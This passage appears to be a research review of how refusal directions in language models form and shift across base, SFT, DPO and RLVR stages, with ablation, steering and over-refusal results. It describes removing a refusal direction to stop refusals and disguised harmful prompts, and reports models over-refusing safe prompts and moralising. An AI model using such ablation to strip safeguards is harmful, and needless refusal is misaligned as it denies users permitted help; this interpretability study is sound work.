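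The removal results for the SFT model are also hard to interpret. Removing the base direction had no effect, but even removing the SFT model's own direction only reduced refusals from 99% to 79%, so there was little effect for the base direction to reproduce. Oddly, removing the SFT direction reduced refusals much more in the instruct model, from 98% to 36%.

Du and colleagues repeated the test on two of the model pairs that Kissane and colleagues had used. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the base model's direction from the instruct model lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 87%, while removing the instruct model's own direction eliminated them. Adding the base model's direction raised refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 9%, while adding the instruct model's own direction raised them to 75%. These results match those for Llama.

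In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the base model's refusal direction from the chat model cut refusals of harmful prompts from 85% to 13%, nearly as low as the 4% achieved by removing the chat model's own direction. Adding the base model's direction on harmless prompts raised refusals from 3% to 27%, compared with 68% for the chat model's own direction. Du and colleagues nevertheless describe both the Qwen and Gemma transfers as unsuccessful.

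Dividing the effect of the base direction by the effect of the chat model's own direction makes the models easier to compare. In Qwen, for example, the base direction lowered refusals by 72 points and the chat model's own direction lowered them by 81, so the ratio is 89%.

| Post-trained model | Share of own direction's effect, removal | Share of own direction's effect, addition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 3% | 8% |
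| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 11% | 10% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 89% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT (Tülu 3) | 0% | 85% |

Forward transfer therefore clearly failed in two of the four models, partly succeeded in Qwen, and succeeded only for addition in the SFT model.

Some of this variation may come from how the researchers prompted the models and extracted the directions. For the Qwen pair, they used the same chat template for both models and took both directions from the same layer and token position. For Llama, they gave the base model a plain layout with the words "User" and "Assistant" and took its direction from the fourth-last token. They took the instruct model's direction from the last token of its own template. In the plain layout, the fourth-last token is probably the end of the user's request, because the line break, the word "Assistant" and the colon come after it.

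In Zhao and colleagues' study, the directions taken at the end of the request and at the last marker were nearly at right angles even within one instruct model, Llama 2. The low similarity between the Llama base and instruct directions may therefore be partly due to the different positions they were taken from, rather than training.

Position can't be the whole explanation, though. Both Gemma directions came from the same layer and the last token, and the two templates were almost identical, yet forward transfer failed. In the SFT version of Llama, adding the base direction worked even though the template and position didn't match.

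### How a shared direction can have a low cosine

The cosine results and the findings of Arditi and colleagues can both be correct, because they come from different comparisons. Du and colleagues compared the instruct model's direction with the base model's. Arditi and colleagues checked only whether the base model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ along the instruct model's direction, and did not compute a direction for the base model.

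Suppose that activations have two numbers. In the instruct model, harmful prompts score 1 higher on the first number and the same on the second, so its direction is (1, 0). In the base model, harmful prompts also score 1 higher on the first number, but they score 5 higher on the second, so its difference in means is (1, 5). The cosine between the two is:

cos = (1 × 1 + 0 × 5) / (1 × √26) ≈ 0.20

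That is an angle of about 79°, and a researcher who saw only this number would conclude that post-training had replaced the direction. But the gap along the instruct direction is 1 in both models. Whether it separates the base model's prompts depends on how much individual prompts vary in the first number. If the variation is normal, the AUROC follows from the formula that Tsatsos used:

| Standard deviation of the first number | Separation | AUROC in the base model along (1, 0) |
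|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | above 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

With little noise, the base model's activations for harmful and harmless requests separate almost perfectly along the instruct direction, despite the cosine of 0.20. In this example, the base model already had the part of the difference that the instruct model uses for refusal, and post-training removed the rest. A base model has to predict whatever text might follow, so a harmful request may change its activations in many ways unrelated to refusal.

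The same example shows why adding and removing a direction can have different results. Suppose the instruct model refuses when the first number is high enough, and a harmful prompt gives (1, 0). Removing the base direction from this activation leaves about (0.96, −0.19), which barely changes the first number, so the model still refuses. But adding the base difference (1, 5) to a harmless prompt's activation raises the first number by 1, just as the instruct model's own direction would. This matches the SFT version of Llama, where adding the base direction works but removing it fails.

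Whether adding the vector causes a refusal also depends on the vector's length and on how easily the model refuses. If the base difference were (0.6, 3), its cosine with the instruct direction would still be 0.20. Adding it to a harmless prompt that started at zero would raise the first number to 0.6, so a model with a refusal threshold of 0.5 would refuse the prompt, but a model with a threshold of 0.8 would not. A difference in threshold between the SFT and instruct models could produce the gap between 85% and 8%, as Du and colleagues' first suggestion implies. They didn't measure the thresholds, so this is a guess.

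Directions with a low cosine similarity can also have similar effects within a single model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes one direction from harmful requests that the model refused and another from benign requests that it refused, comparing each set with benign requests that it answered. The cosine between the two directions was about 0.10, but steering with either had broadly similar effects on refusal. Sampling noise can't explain the low cosine, because harmful-request directions recomputed from small random subsets of the prompts had an average cosine of 0.96 with the original.

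*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that a single direction is enough to control safety refusals, both when added and when removed, but that several distinct directions work about equally well. A procedure that keeps only the most effective direction could therefore select different directions in a base model and its instruct version, even if both models contained the same set. This makes the cosine similarity between the selected directions weak evidence about whether the models refuse in the same way. The steering results are better evidence because they test how a direction affects the model's behavior.

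### Directions that transfer forwards

The same researchers, Du and colleagues, found that a direction for truthfulness transfers well. They computed it as the difference in means between true and false statements, such as statements about which country a city is in. They used five collections of statements to compute the direction and a sixth to test it, and repeated this until each collection had been the test set once.

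In the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy of a probe based on the base model's direction ranged from 2.3 percentage points below to 3.8 points above that of a probe based on the instruct model's own direction. The base direction also worked about as well for steering. Du and colleagues measured how far adding or subtracting the direction moved the model's answer from "TRUE" to "FALSE" or back. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model gives the opposite answer with complete certainty. For statements about cities, the score was 0.90 with the base direction and 0.88 with the instruct model's own. The largest difference on any of the six collections was 0.04. Du and colleagues found similar results in the SFT version of Llama and in Mistral 7B.

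The truthfulness and refusal results are not fully comparable. For truthfulness, researchers read activations from all three Llama models at the same layer and at the end of the same statements, but for refusal, the templates and token positions differed. The base model could also do the truthfulness task, with steering scores of 0.61 to 0.83 for its own direction, whereas it rarely refused anything. Forward transfer is more likely to work when the base model already shows the behaviour, because researchers can then check that they have found the right direction.

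*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) finds that steering vectors for reasoning also transfer better from base to instruct models than the reverse. It uses reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's reasoning when added to its activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors from the base model gave the instruct model 74% of the gain that its own vectors did, while vectors from the instruct model gave the base model only 28%. The corresponding figures were 94% and 38% for the smaller of two Qwen2.5 pairs, and 55% and 36% for the larger. The reasoning vectors transferred from base to instruct in the same Llama pair where the refusal direction failed to, so turning this base model into an assistant doesn't stop every vector from transferring.

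### What each test can establish

The direction extracted from the instruct model also appears in the base model's activations, but this evidence is correlational. It doesn't show that later layers use the direction, or that the direction represents refusal rather than harm. Arditi and colleagues' claim that the direction exists before safety training is therefore better supported than their claim that safety training repurposes it for refusal.

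In backward transfer, if adding the instruct direction makes the base model refuse, then the base model's later layers can already turn that direction into a refusal. They may never do so without the intervention, because the base model's own activations may never move far enough along the direction. The result also depends on how strongly the direction is added, which Kissane and colleagues could adjust, while Du and colleagues added it at its original length. A strong enough addition might produce refusals in a base model that hardly responds to the direction in normal use. Removing the direction avoids this problem, but only if the base model refuses often enough for a drop to be visible.

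Forward transfer asks whether the base model already had a direction that works in the instruct model. Success is informative, because a direction computed before post-training could hardly control refusal afterwards by accident. Failure has several possible causes:

- The base model has no refusal direction.
- It has one, but post-training replaced it.
- It has one, but comparing harmful with harmless prompts doesn't find it.

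The last of these is a serious possibility in Llama-3.1-8B. The base model refuses 21% of harmful prompts and answers or rambles in response to the rest, so its average activation for harmful prompts mostly reflects cases in which it doesn't refuse. The instruct model refuses 98%, so harm and refusal nearly always occur together. The same calculation can therefore give something close to a harm direction in the base model and a mixture of harm and refusal in the instruct model, even if both models have identical refusal directions. Comparing the harmful prompts that the base model refuses with those it answers would be a fairer way to look for its refusal direction.

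Both studies tested Gemma 2 9B, so their results can be read together for that model. Removing the instruct direction nearly stopped the base model's refusals, but removing the base direction left most of the instruct model's refusals in place. The base model therefore already used something along the instruct direction to refuse, although the difference between its representations of harmful and harmless prompts points mostly in another direction. In this pair, post-training appears to have strengthened an existing refusal mechanism. The evidence for Llama-3.1-8B is less complete, because Du and colleagues' steering results cover only forward transfer and the base direction had little effect on the base model's own refusals.

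## Following the representation through the stages of post-training

Researchers can use checkpoints from each stage of post-training to find out when a change happened, whereas a matched pair of models shows only that it happened. If removing a refusal direction stops refusals in the SFT checkpoint but has no effect in the base model, the change probably happened during SFT, and the later DPO and RLVR stages cannot have caused it.

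### What a checkpoint series can date

Suppose a researcher computes a refusal direction at every checkpoint of two model families, then takes its cosine with the final model's direction. These numbers are invented:

| Family | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 1 |

A before-and-after comparison gives 0.20 for both families, but measurements after each stage show that most of the turn happened during SFT in family A and during DPO in family B.

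Following the representation through the stages doesn't show what caused it to turn, because each stage changes several things at once and builds on the one before. *Similar Models Learn Differently* compared six models that differed only in the last part of their pre-training. They refused harmful requests at similar rates after SFT but at different rates after DPO. After DPO, the model with safety data in its pre-training refused most consistently.

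The researchers measured the spread with an F statistic, which compares differences between models with differences between repeated runs of the same model. It rose from 3.3 after SFT to 16.4 after DPO. With six models and three runs of each, 3.3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, so the models may have differed slightly before DPO. But a researcher with only one of these series would have attributed the whole change to DPO, even though it also depended on data from before SFT.

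### OLMo's refusal direction from base to final model

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets compared five checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B: the base model, one checkpoint each from SFT, DPO and RLVR, and the final instruct model. At each of the model's 16 layers, Labunets computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts, at the position where the model predicts the first token of its reply. Labunets used a separate model, WildGuard, to classify replies as refusals or non-refusals.

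Labunets used four measures:

- the fall in the refusal rate when the direction is removed;
- the cosine between each checkpoint's direction and the final model's;
- the norm, or length, of the difference in means, which shows how far apart the average harmful and harmless activations are;
- the stable rank, which shows how nearly the harmful prompts all differ from the harmless average in the same direction.

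To get the stable rank, Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from each harmful prompt's activation, which leaves one difference vector per prompt:

stable rank = total squared length of the difference vectors / their squared length along the best single direction

If four prompts give the differences (3, 0), (3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), the total squared length is 36, of which 27 lies along the first axis, so the stable rank is 36/27, or about 1.33. If all four were (3, 0), it would be 1. In the final OLMo model, sets of 60 prompts had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3. The measure includes the average difference, so a large gap between harmful and harmless prompts keeps the stable rank low even if the prompts also differ from one another in many smaller ways.

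The paper gives the checkpoint results as plots, which show a clear pattern:

| Checkpoint | Harmful prompts refused | Effect of removing its direction | Similarity to the final direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Few | Negligible | Low |
| SFT | Nearly all | Clear | High |
| DPO | Nearly all | Much larger | High |
| RLVR | Nearly all | Much larger | High |
| Final | Nearly all | Much larger | Same direction |

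The norm and stable rank also changed little after SFT. A working refusal direction was therefore in place by the end of SFT and persisted through the later stages.

It's less clear why removing the direction had a larger effect after DPO, when its orientation and length had hardly changed. The SFT model may have had other ways to produce a refusal that later training weakened. Its tendency to refuse may also have been so strong that removing one direction wasn't enough to stop it. The SFT version of Llama that Du and colleagues tested was similarly resistant to removal, so this may be common in SFT checkpoints. Measuring how strongly each checkpoint favours refusal words before and after the removal would help distinguish these explanations.

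The base model's result is weaker evidence, because that model seldom refused and hadn't learned the chat format. Labunets acknowledges that the base model may have refusal mechanisms that this method can't find. The later checkpoints, by contrast, refused nearly every harmful prompt, so the direction could represent harm, refusal or both. Labunets also estimated and tested each direction on the same prompts, and studied only one small model.

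*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the direction keeps its function, across four model families. The researchers estimated a refusal vector at the SFT checkpoint and used it to steer models that had gone through further training, including ordinary DPO, on 1,000 harmful and benign prompts. The vector still controlled refusal after every training method except amplification forward steering, where the refusal direction may have rotated away from the SFT vector rather than disappeared. The other results agree with the OLMo series and are stronger evidence than a high cosine similarity, because they show that later layers still respond to the direction in the same way.

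### Why refusals might share a direction

Labunets proposes that the refusal direction is so concentrated because refusals start so similarly. Many begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry". During SFT, the loss on the first token of the reply pushes the final-layer activation in this direction:

push = output vector of the desired token − average output vector of the tokens the model currently predicts

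The model scores a token by comparing the token's output vector with the final activation. If the desired token is always "I", the first term is the same for every harmful prompt, so the pushes have a large part in common. The stable rank of the desired tokens is 1 divided by the share of the most common one. It is 1 if every refusal starts with "I", 2 if half do, and 16 if refusals are split evenly among 16 openings.

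To test this account, Labunets took the finished instruct model, made a tiny training update on one prompt and reply, measured how the activations moved, and undid the update. Updates towards a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction, while updates towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. At a middle layer, the main axis of these movements had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign. The movements had about the same stable rank as the activation differences between harmful and harmless prompts.

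This doesn't show that SFT created the direction, though it is what we would expect if it had. In the finished model, the later layers turn this direction into a refusal, so a training update that makes refusal more likely would tend to move activations along it, whether the direction came from SFT or from pre-training. Repeating the measurement on the base model, which has had no refusal training, would better test where the direction came from.

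Labunets also varied the refusals. With the model frozen, pairing 80 harmful prompts with refusals that began in up to 16 different ways raised the stable rank of the training gradients. The rank was about twice as high at a middle layer as at the last layer, so the variety in the first word wasn't lost as the gradients passed back through the network.

In another experiment, Labunets trained the instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions it had previously answered. Each training run used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different refusal openings, each used equally often. The comparison used the first checkpoint where each run refused at least 60% of the questions, so that differences in the refusal rate wouldn't distort the results. With more openings, the stable rank was higher and removing a single direction reduced refusals less. The largest reduction during training was 55 percentage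 points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

The wording of the refusals thus affected the geometry even when the requests were harmless, so a low stable rank in a developer's model may reflect how its refusals begin more than how it represents harm. However, the experiment started from a model that could already refuse, so the training may have connected chemistry questions to an existing refusal mechanism.

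In these runs, the effect of removing the direction peaked when the model first reached its maximum refusal rate, then declined with further training. A single checkpoint at the end of SFT would miss such a peak, so the difference between OLMo's SFT and DPO checkpoints may depend partly on where the developer stopped each stage.

### Several directions in one round of safety training

A difference in means always gives one direction, however many ways safety training changed the model. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead started from changes in activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training, once with SFT and once with DPO, on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. Many of the harmful prompts were disguised to get past the model's existing refusals. The training cut the average score for harmful answers to disguised requests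 from 0.65 to 0.05.

The researchers ran the training prompts through the model before and after this training and recorded the activations at each layer, at the position of the first generated token. They then fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones:

new activation ≈ **W** × old activation + **b**

If **W** were the identity matrix **I**, which leaves an activation unchanged, every prompt's activation would shift by the same vector **b**. The matrix **W** − **I** therefore captures how the shift depends on the prompt. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much change each accounts for.

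Pan and colleagues define the effective rank as the number of directions needed to reach a chosen share of the total squared change. In an invented example with two numbers per activation, training increases the first number by 80% and the second by 10%. The squares of these changes are 0.64 and 0.01, so the larger change accounts for 0.64/0.65, or 98.5%, of the total. The effective rank is therefore 1 for a threshold of 95% and 2 for a threshold of 99%.

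In the SFT model, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers at every threshold tested. It peaked around layer 20 and fell back to 1 at the last layer. In the DPO model, it kept rising through the last layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that DPO leads to more varied outputs because it trains on pairs of responses.

At the later layers, the largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse about as accurately as a probe fitted for that purpose. Removing the largest direction at layer 25 stopped the fine-tuned model from refusing. To interpret the smaller directions, the researchers used relevance propagation, which traces a score back through the network and divides it among the input words or earlier directions. At layer 14, they found:

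| Direction, by size | Words that activated it most | Contribution to the largest direction at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful subjects, such as "divisive" and "ideologies" | 0.517 |
| 2 | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| 5 | "ChatGPT" | 0.094 |
| 6 | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |

The smaller directions responded to features of the disguise rather than to harm. Removing the sixth direction stopped the model from refusing one family of disguised requests but left its refusals of the others mostly unchanged, which is good evidence that this direction had a separate role. The interpretations of the second and fifth directions are less certain because the words in the table come from one handwritten prompt.

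After about layer 15, the directions did not predict refusal any more accurately, but the predictions became more certain. The fine-tuned model apparently computed whether to refuse by the middle of the network and then strengthened that signal in later layers.

This is compatible with the low stable ranks in OLMo, because one direction can account for nearly all of a change while smaller ones still affect particular kinds of request. In the invented example, the stable rank of the change is 0.65/0.64, or about 1.02, even though reaching 99% takes two directions. The measurements also differ, since Labunets compared harmful with harmless prompts within one model, while Pan and colleagues compared the same prompts before and after training.

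Both studies suggest that the number of directions depends on the training data. Labunets raised the stable rank by varying the refusals, and the smaller directions in Llama correspond to kinds of disguise in the training set. Pan and colleagues expect more directions to appear with more varied data.

The study started from an instruct model that already refused plainly harmful requests, so it doesn't show how a base model learns to refuse. The map is fitted from the old activations alone, so any difference between prompts that it uses must have existed before the extra training. That fits the view that safety training makes new use of existing information.

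It's also uncertain what the SFT version learned. In the main text, Pan and colleagues describe its target outputs as refusals, but in the appendix they describe them as labels marking prompts safe or unsafe. If the targets were labels, the largest direction could represent whether the model classifies the prompt as unsafe rather than whether it refuses.

### Changes that have nothing to do with harm

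A change in the harm or refusal direction during SFT is only evidence about safety training if it is larger than, or different from, the changes SFT causes elsewhere. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the overall geometry of Tülu 3.1 8B, from the same family as the SFT model that Du and colleagues used. They recorded last-layer activations at the final token of each text and calculated how evenly their variation was spread over different directions:

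effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i. If four directions have 25% each, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2. Pan and colleagues used a different effective rank, which counts directions up to a threshold.

The effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO, as the activations spread over more directions, and fell throughout RLVR, as they became more concentrated. Li and colleagues link the concentration to a narrower range of solutions. After RLVR, the model did better on a set of competition mathematics problems when it had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when it had 256. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational.

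The change in effective rank doesn't show how the representation of harmful requests changed, because a direction can matter a great deal while accounting for little of the variation. When Li and colleagues tested OLMo 2 7B on science questions, accuracy fell from 97% to 16% if they kept only the ten directions with the most variation, but stayed at 97% if they removed those ten and kept the rest. A harm direction could similarly stay intact while the effective rank rises or falls. But SFT reshapes the activations in general, so a harm direction that moves during SFT may simply be part of that broader change.

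A probe can also improve at SFT on a task unrelated to safety. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave OLMo 2 7B a list that matched names with tasks, then some distracting text, and then asked for one person's task. At the final token of the question, they trained a probe to identify the correct task. Each checkpoint answered 400 questions:

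| | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers by the model | 194 | 58 | 49 | 48 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.787 | 0.953 | Little change | Little change |

The model and the probe both became much more accurate during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then levelled off. The base model already encoded much of the information, since the probe identified the task 79% of the time while the model answered only about half the questions correctly.

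SFT may have raised the probe's accuracy by teaching the model to answer questions. If the model is about to name the correct task, its activation at the last token should contain that answer in a form the probe can easily read. The same could happen with harmful requests, so a higher AUROC after SFT may reflect the model's decision to refuse rather than better recognition of harm.

The jump on the list task is too large to be sampling noise, but it comes from one model family, and Ravulapalli and Chadha say that some of the data and code needed to reproduce it are not yet public. They also point out that the results don't show which stage formed the representation.

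Their results for reinforcement learning show why the choice of probe matters when comparing checkpoints. They followed a model through reinforcement learning on code. On the list task, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model and left unchanged fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the unchanged probe's loss came from its no longer matching the activations. A researcher who used only that probe would have overestimated how much readable information the model lost. The reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos examined barely changed, so the effect evidently varies between training runs.

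### The gap in evidence on RLHF

None of these checkpoint series includes RLHF in the strict sense, which uses a learned reward model. No study found so far follows the internal representation of harmful requests through such training. Zhao and colleagues leave tracking harmfulness through SFT or reinforcement learning to future work. Most evidence on what happens after SFT comes from models trained with DPO, ORPO or RLVR.

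RLHF could plausibly have different effects from DPO, ORPO and RLVR. DPO and ORPO usually train on a fixed set of response pairs, while RLHF scores responses that the model writes during training. RLVR also scores the model's own responses, but OLMo 2's RLVR tasks were unrelated to harm. The refusal direction survived RLVR, but this is weak evidence that it would survive RLHF, where the reward model may directly favour or penalise refusals.

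Published work on RLHF mostly reports behaviour. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) compares seven-billion-parameter models after SFT and after RLHF. The SFT model had some ability to identify harmful prompts but could still be led into giving harmful answers. This was harder to do with the RLHF model. The difference could come from better recognition of harm or from a stronger link between recognition and refusal.

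*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, ends with RLHF on prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The developers used an existing reward model and tracked reward scores and response length, but not activations. Probing the checkpoints from just before and after that stage would be a direct way to start filling the gap.

The closest available result comes from *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), which trains models with reinforcement learning on harmful prompts and takes the reward from a probe on a model's activations instead of from a model of human preferences. After 400 updates to a Mistral model and 1,000 to a Llama model, the original probe still scored 0.85 and 0.86 on the trained models' activations. The rate of harmful answers fell to 1%, but the models also began to write long moralising replies and answered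 only 40% and 58% of XSTest's safe prompts. Reinforcement learning aimed directly at harm can therefore change behaviour drastically while a probe from before the training still works fairly well. A reward model trained on human preferences might not have the same effect, especially if it also rewards helpful answers to harmless requests.

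## Training experiments that vary the safety training itself

A developer's checkpoints come from a single training recipe, so researchers can't use them to learn how other data or another objective would have changed the model. To find out, they train their own copies of one model and vary a single factor, which is the most specific of the designs ranked earlier. These experiments are small. None of the models below has more than nine billion parameters, and in one study the safety training lasted only about 16 weight updates.

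### DPO and toxic language in GPT-2

One early experiment concerns toxic text, not refusals. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, began by looking for the parts of GPT-2 medium, a small base model with 24 layers, that make it write insults. Each layer's MLP has 4,096 neurons, and its output is a sum over them:

MLP(**x**) = Σ σ(**x** · **k**ᵢ) **v**ᵢ

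The key vector **k**ᵢ determines which activations **x** switch neuron i on, and the neuron then adds its value vector **v**ᵢ to the residual stream. The function σ passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps negative ones to nearly zero.

The researchers trained a toxicity probe on about 560,000 labelled comments and searched for value vectors that point the same way as the probe. When converted into tokens, the closest matches were mostly insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, so the vectors affect what the model writes.

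Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and the score fell to 0.208. The weights barely changed; every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old version, and all the toxic value vectors remained. The neurons associated with those vectors fired less because earlier layers now added a consistent shift to the residual stream.

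In an invented example, a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0), and a prompt produces the activation (2, 1). The dot product is 2, so the neuron outputs almost twice its value vector. After DPO, earlier layers add (−2.2, 0) to the activation. The dot product falls to −0.2 and the neuron outputs almost nothing, although its own weights haven't changed.

The shift came largely from neurons that were inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron still has a slightly negative activation. If that activation is −0.1 and training moves the neuron's value vector by 0.02, the residual stream moves by −0.002. A thousand such changes add up to −2, which is enough to switch off the toxic neuron in the example, even though no single weight changes much. When the researchers made seven toxic neurons easier to activate without retraining the model, toxicity returned to 0.458.

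DPO therefore left the old mechanism in place and changed whether the model used it. The shift also changes the representation at the layers it passes through, so whether the result is better described as a change in use or a change in representation depends on the layer.

The GPT-2 medium experiment is weaker evidence about safety training as developers practise it. The model doesn't follow instructions or refuse requests, and the researchers applied DPO directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. They used the same toxicity probe to find the toxic vectors and to generate the toxic half of the training pairs, so the training targeted the feature they later examined. They suspect that the weights moved so little because DPO penalises departures from the original model, but they didn't test this.

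### Weight changes that act mainly on unsafe inputs

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied refusal in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, using an artificial language in which they defined what counts as unsafe. Each input combines tokens for a task with a text generated by a formal grammar. Whether the input is safe depends on the combination, although some tasks and texts are unsafe more often than others. Similarly, in English, a request to design a bomb is unsafe, but requests to design a bicycle or recount the history of bombs are safe.

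The researchers taught a small transformer the grammar and the tasks, then taught it to follow instructions. Finally they trained it to answer every unsafe input with the same "null" token, using SFT, DPO or unlearning, which also pushes down the probability of the unsafe answer. Only the last step involves safety, so they could attribute the change in each weight matrix to it:

Δ**W** = **W** after safety training − **W** before

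In the last layers, Δ**W** had almost no effect on safe inputs and a much larger effect on unsafe ones. Its outputs also lay mostly in directions that the old matrix hardly used. This was much less true when the researchers continued ordinary instruction training instead.

A two-number example shows what this does. Suppose the old matrix keeps the first number of its input and drops the second, and Δ**W** passes the second number through:

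| Input | Output before | Added by Δ**W** | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Unsafe: (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) |

The two outputs are identical before safety training and distinct afterwards. A probe on the output would detect a new representation of harm, but the matrix could only separate the outputs because its inputs already differed. In the real network, the inputs could have changed too, because training also altered the earlier layers.

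Jain and colleagues measured the clusters by comparing each activation's distance from the average unsafe activation with its distance from the average safe one. Safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers, and the clusters were farther apart with DPO and unlearning than with SFT. Adding a larger multiple of Δ**W** to the old weights moved the clusters even farther apart without reducing performance on safe inputs. This is causal evidence that these small weight changes produce the refusals.

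The unsafe cluster was also nearly one-dimensional, with its largest singular value making up about 62% of the total, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. This may be because every refusal here is the same token, since the OLMo refusal-geometry study linked concentrated refusal directions to refusals that begin alike. The researchers averaged activations over positions running from the end of the input into the output, so the clusters may partly reflect the refusal token itself.

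The model still answered some disguised unsafe inputs. Their activations resembled those of safe inputs, and Δ**W** barely acted on them, so this model seems to have failed to detect that they were unsafe. Results were more mixed in real instruct models. Zhao and colleagues found that more than half of the harmful requests a model accepted still registered as harmful at the end of the request.

Jain and colleagues also looked for the clusters in real models by running 500 safe and unsafe instructions through Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and their chat versions. They found similar clustering in the chat models. But these released chat models differ from their base models in more than safety training, so only the experiments with the artificial language support the claim that safety data alone caused the change.

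Later work supports parts of both accounts in larger models. Weng and colleagues found that post-training increased how strongly the MLPs promoted refusal in all 18 of their matched pairs, which agrees with the role of MLP weights in the artificial language. They also found some of this effect in base models, so post-training doesn't always create the connection. Released pairs can't show whether the training objective matters, because testing that requires training the same real base model in several ways.

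### Three objectives from the same starting models

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* varies the safety training of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained each model with ordinary SFT, with ORPO, and with reasoning-augmented SFT, in which the example response first explains why the request is safe or harmful. They updated all the weights and kept the hyperparameters the same.

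They then measured how often each version gave a harmful answer, using 2,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 direct and disguised ones from StrongREJECT. They measured over-refusal on XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Lower is better in every column:

| Model and training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
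| Llama, untrained | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, untrained | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, untrained | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
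| Qwen, reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the fewest harmful answers on both tests in all three models, though its lead over reasoning SFT on StrongREJECT was negligible in Qwen. SFT produced the most over-refusal in every model.

The training objective may not be the only reason for ORPO's low harmful rates. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 benign prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs a preferred and a rejected response for each prompt, so the researchers matched the 4,000 prompts against the original BeaverTails data, which gave them 11,179 examples. The paper doesn't mention any Alpaca prompts in this set. If there were none, ORPO's data was far more concentrated on safety, which could explain the low rates even if preference optimisation has no special effect. At the stated batch size and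 three passes through the data, ORPO also took about 260 updates, compared with about 470 for each kind of SFT.

The Qwen rows are also in doubt because the "untrained" model may already have been post-trained. The paper calls Qwen3-8B a reasoning model and describes switching its thinking mode on or off for training, a feature of Qwen's post-trained models. The "untrained" Qwen gave about half as many harmful answers on StrongREJECT as the other two, though instruction data in its pre-training could also explain the low rate. If the researchers started from the post-trained version, these runs show how safety training modifies an existing assistant.

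#### How the refusal directions moved

The researchers computed the difference between the mean activations for 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts at every layer of every version. All three objectives moved this direction away from the starting model's, and the resulting directions also differed from one another. In all three model families, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning version's.

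Sampling noise is unlikely to explain this. When the researchers recomputed the directions from resampled prompts, the cosine with the original stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where it was between 0.7 and 0.8. The similarity between SFT and ORPO is unsurprising, because ORPO's loss includes the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response, plus a term favouring that response over the rejected one.

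How far the directions diverged depended on the layer and the model. In Gemma, the three directions partly converged again in layers 13 to 21, and the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions then fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, only the SFT and ORPO directions converged in the middle layers. The directions converged least in Llama. The researchers suggest that Gemma's directions stay closer because its developer trained it to imitate a larger model, but they didn't test this.

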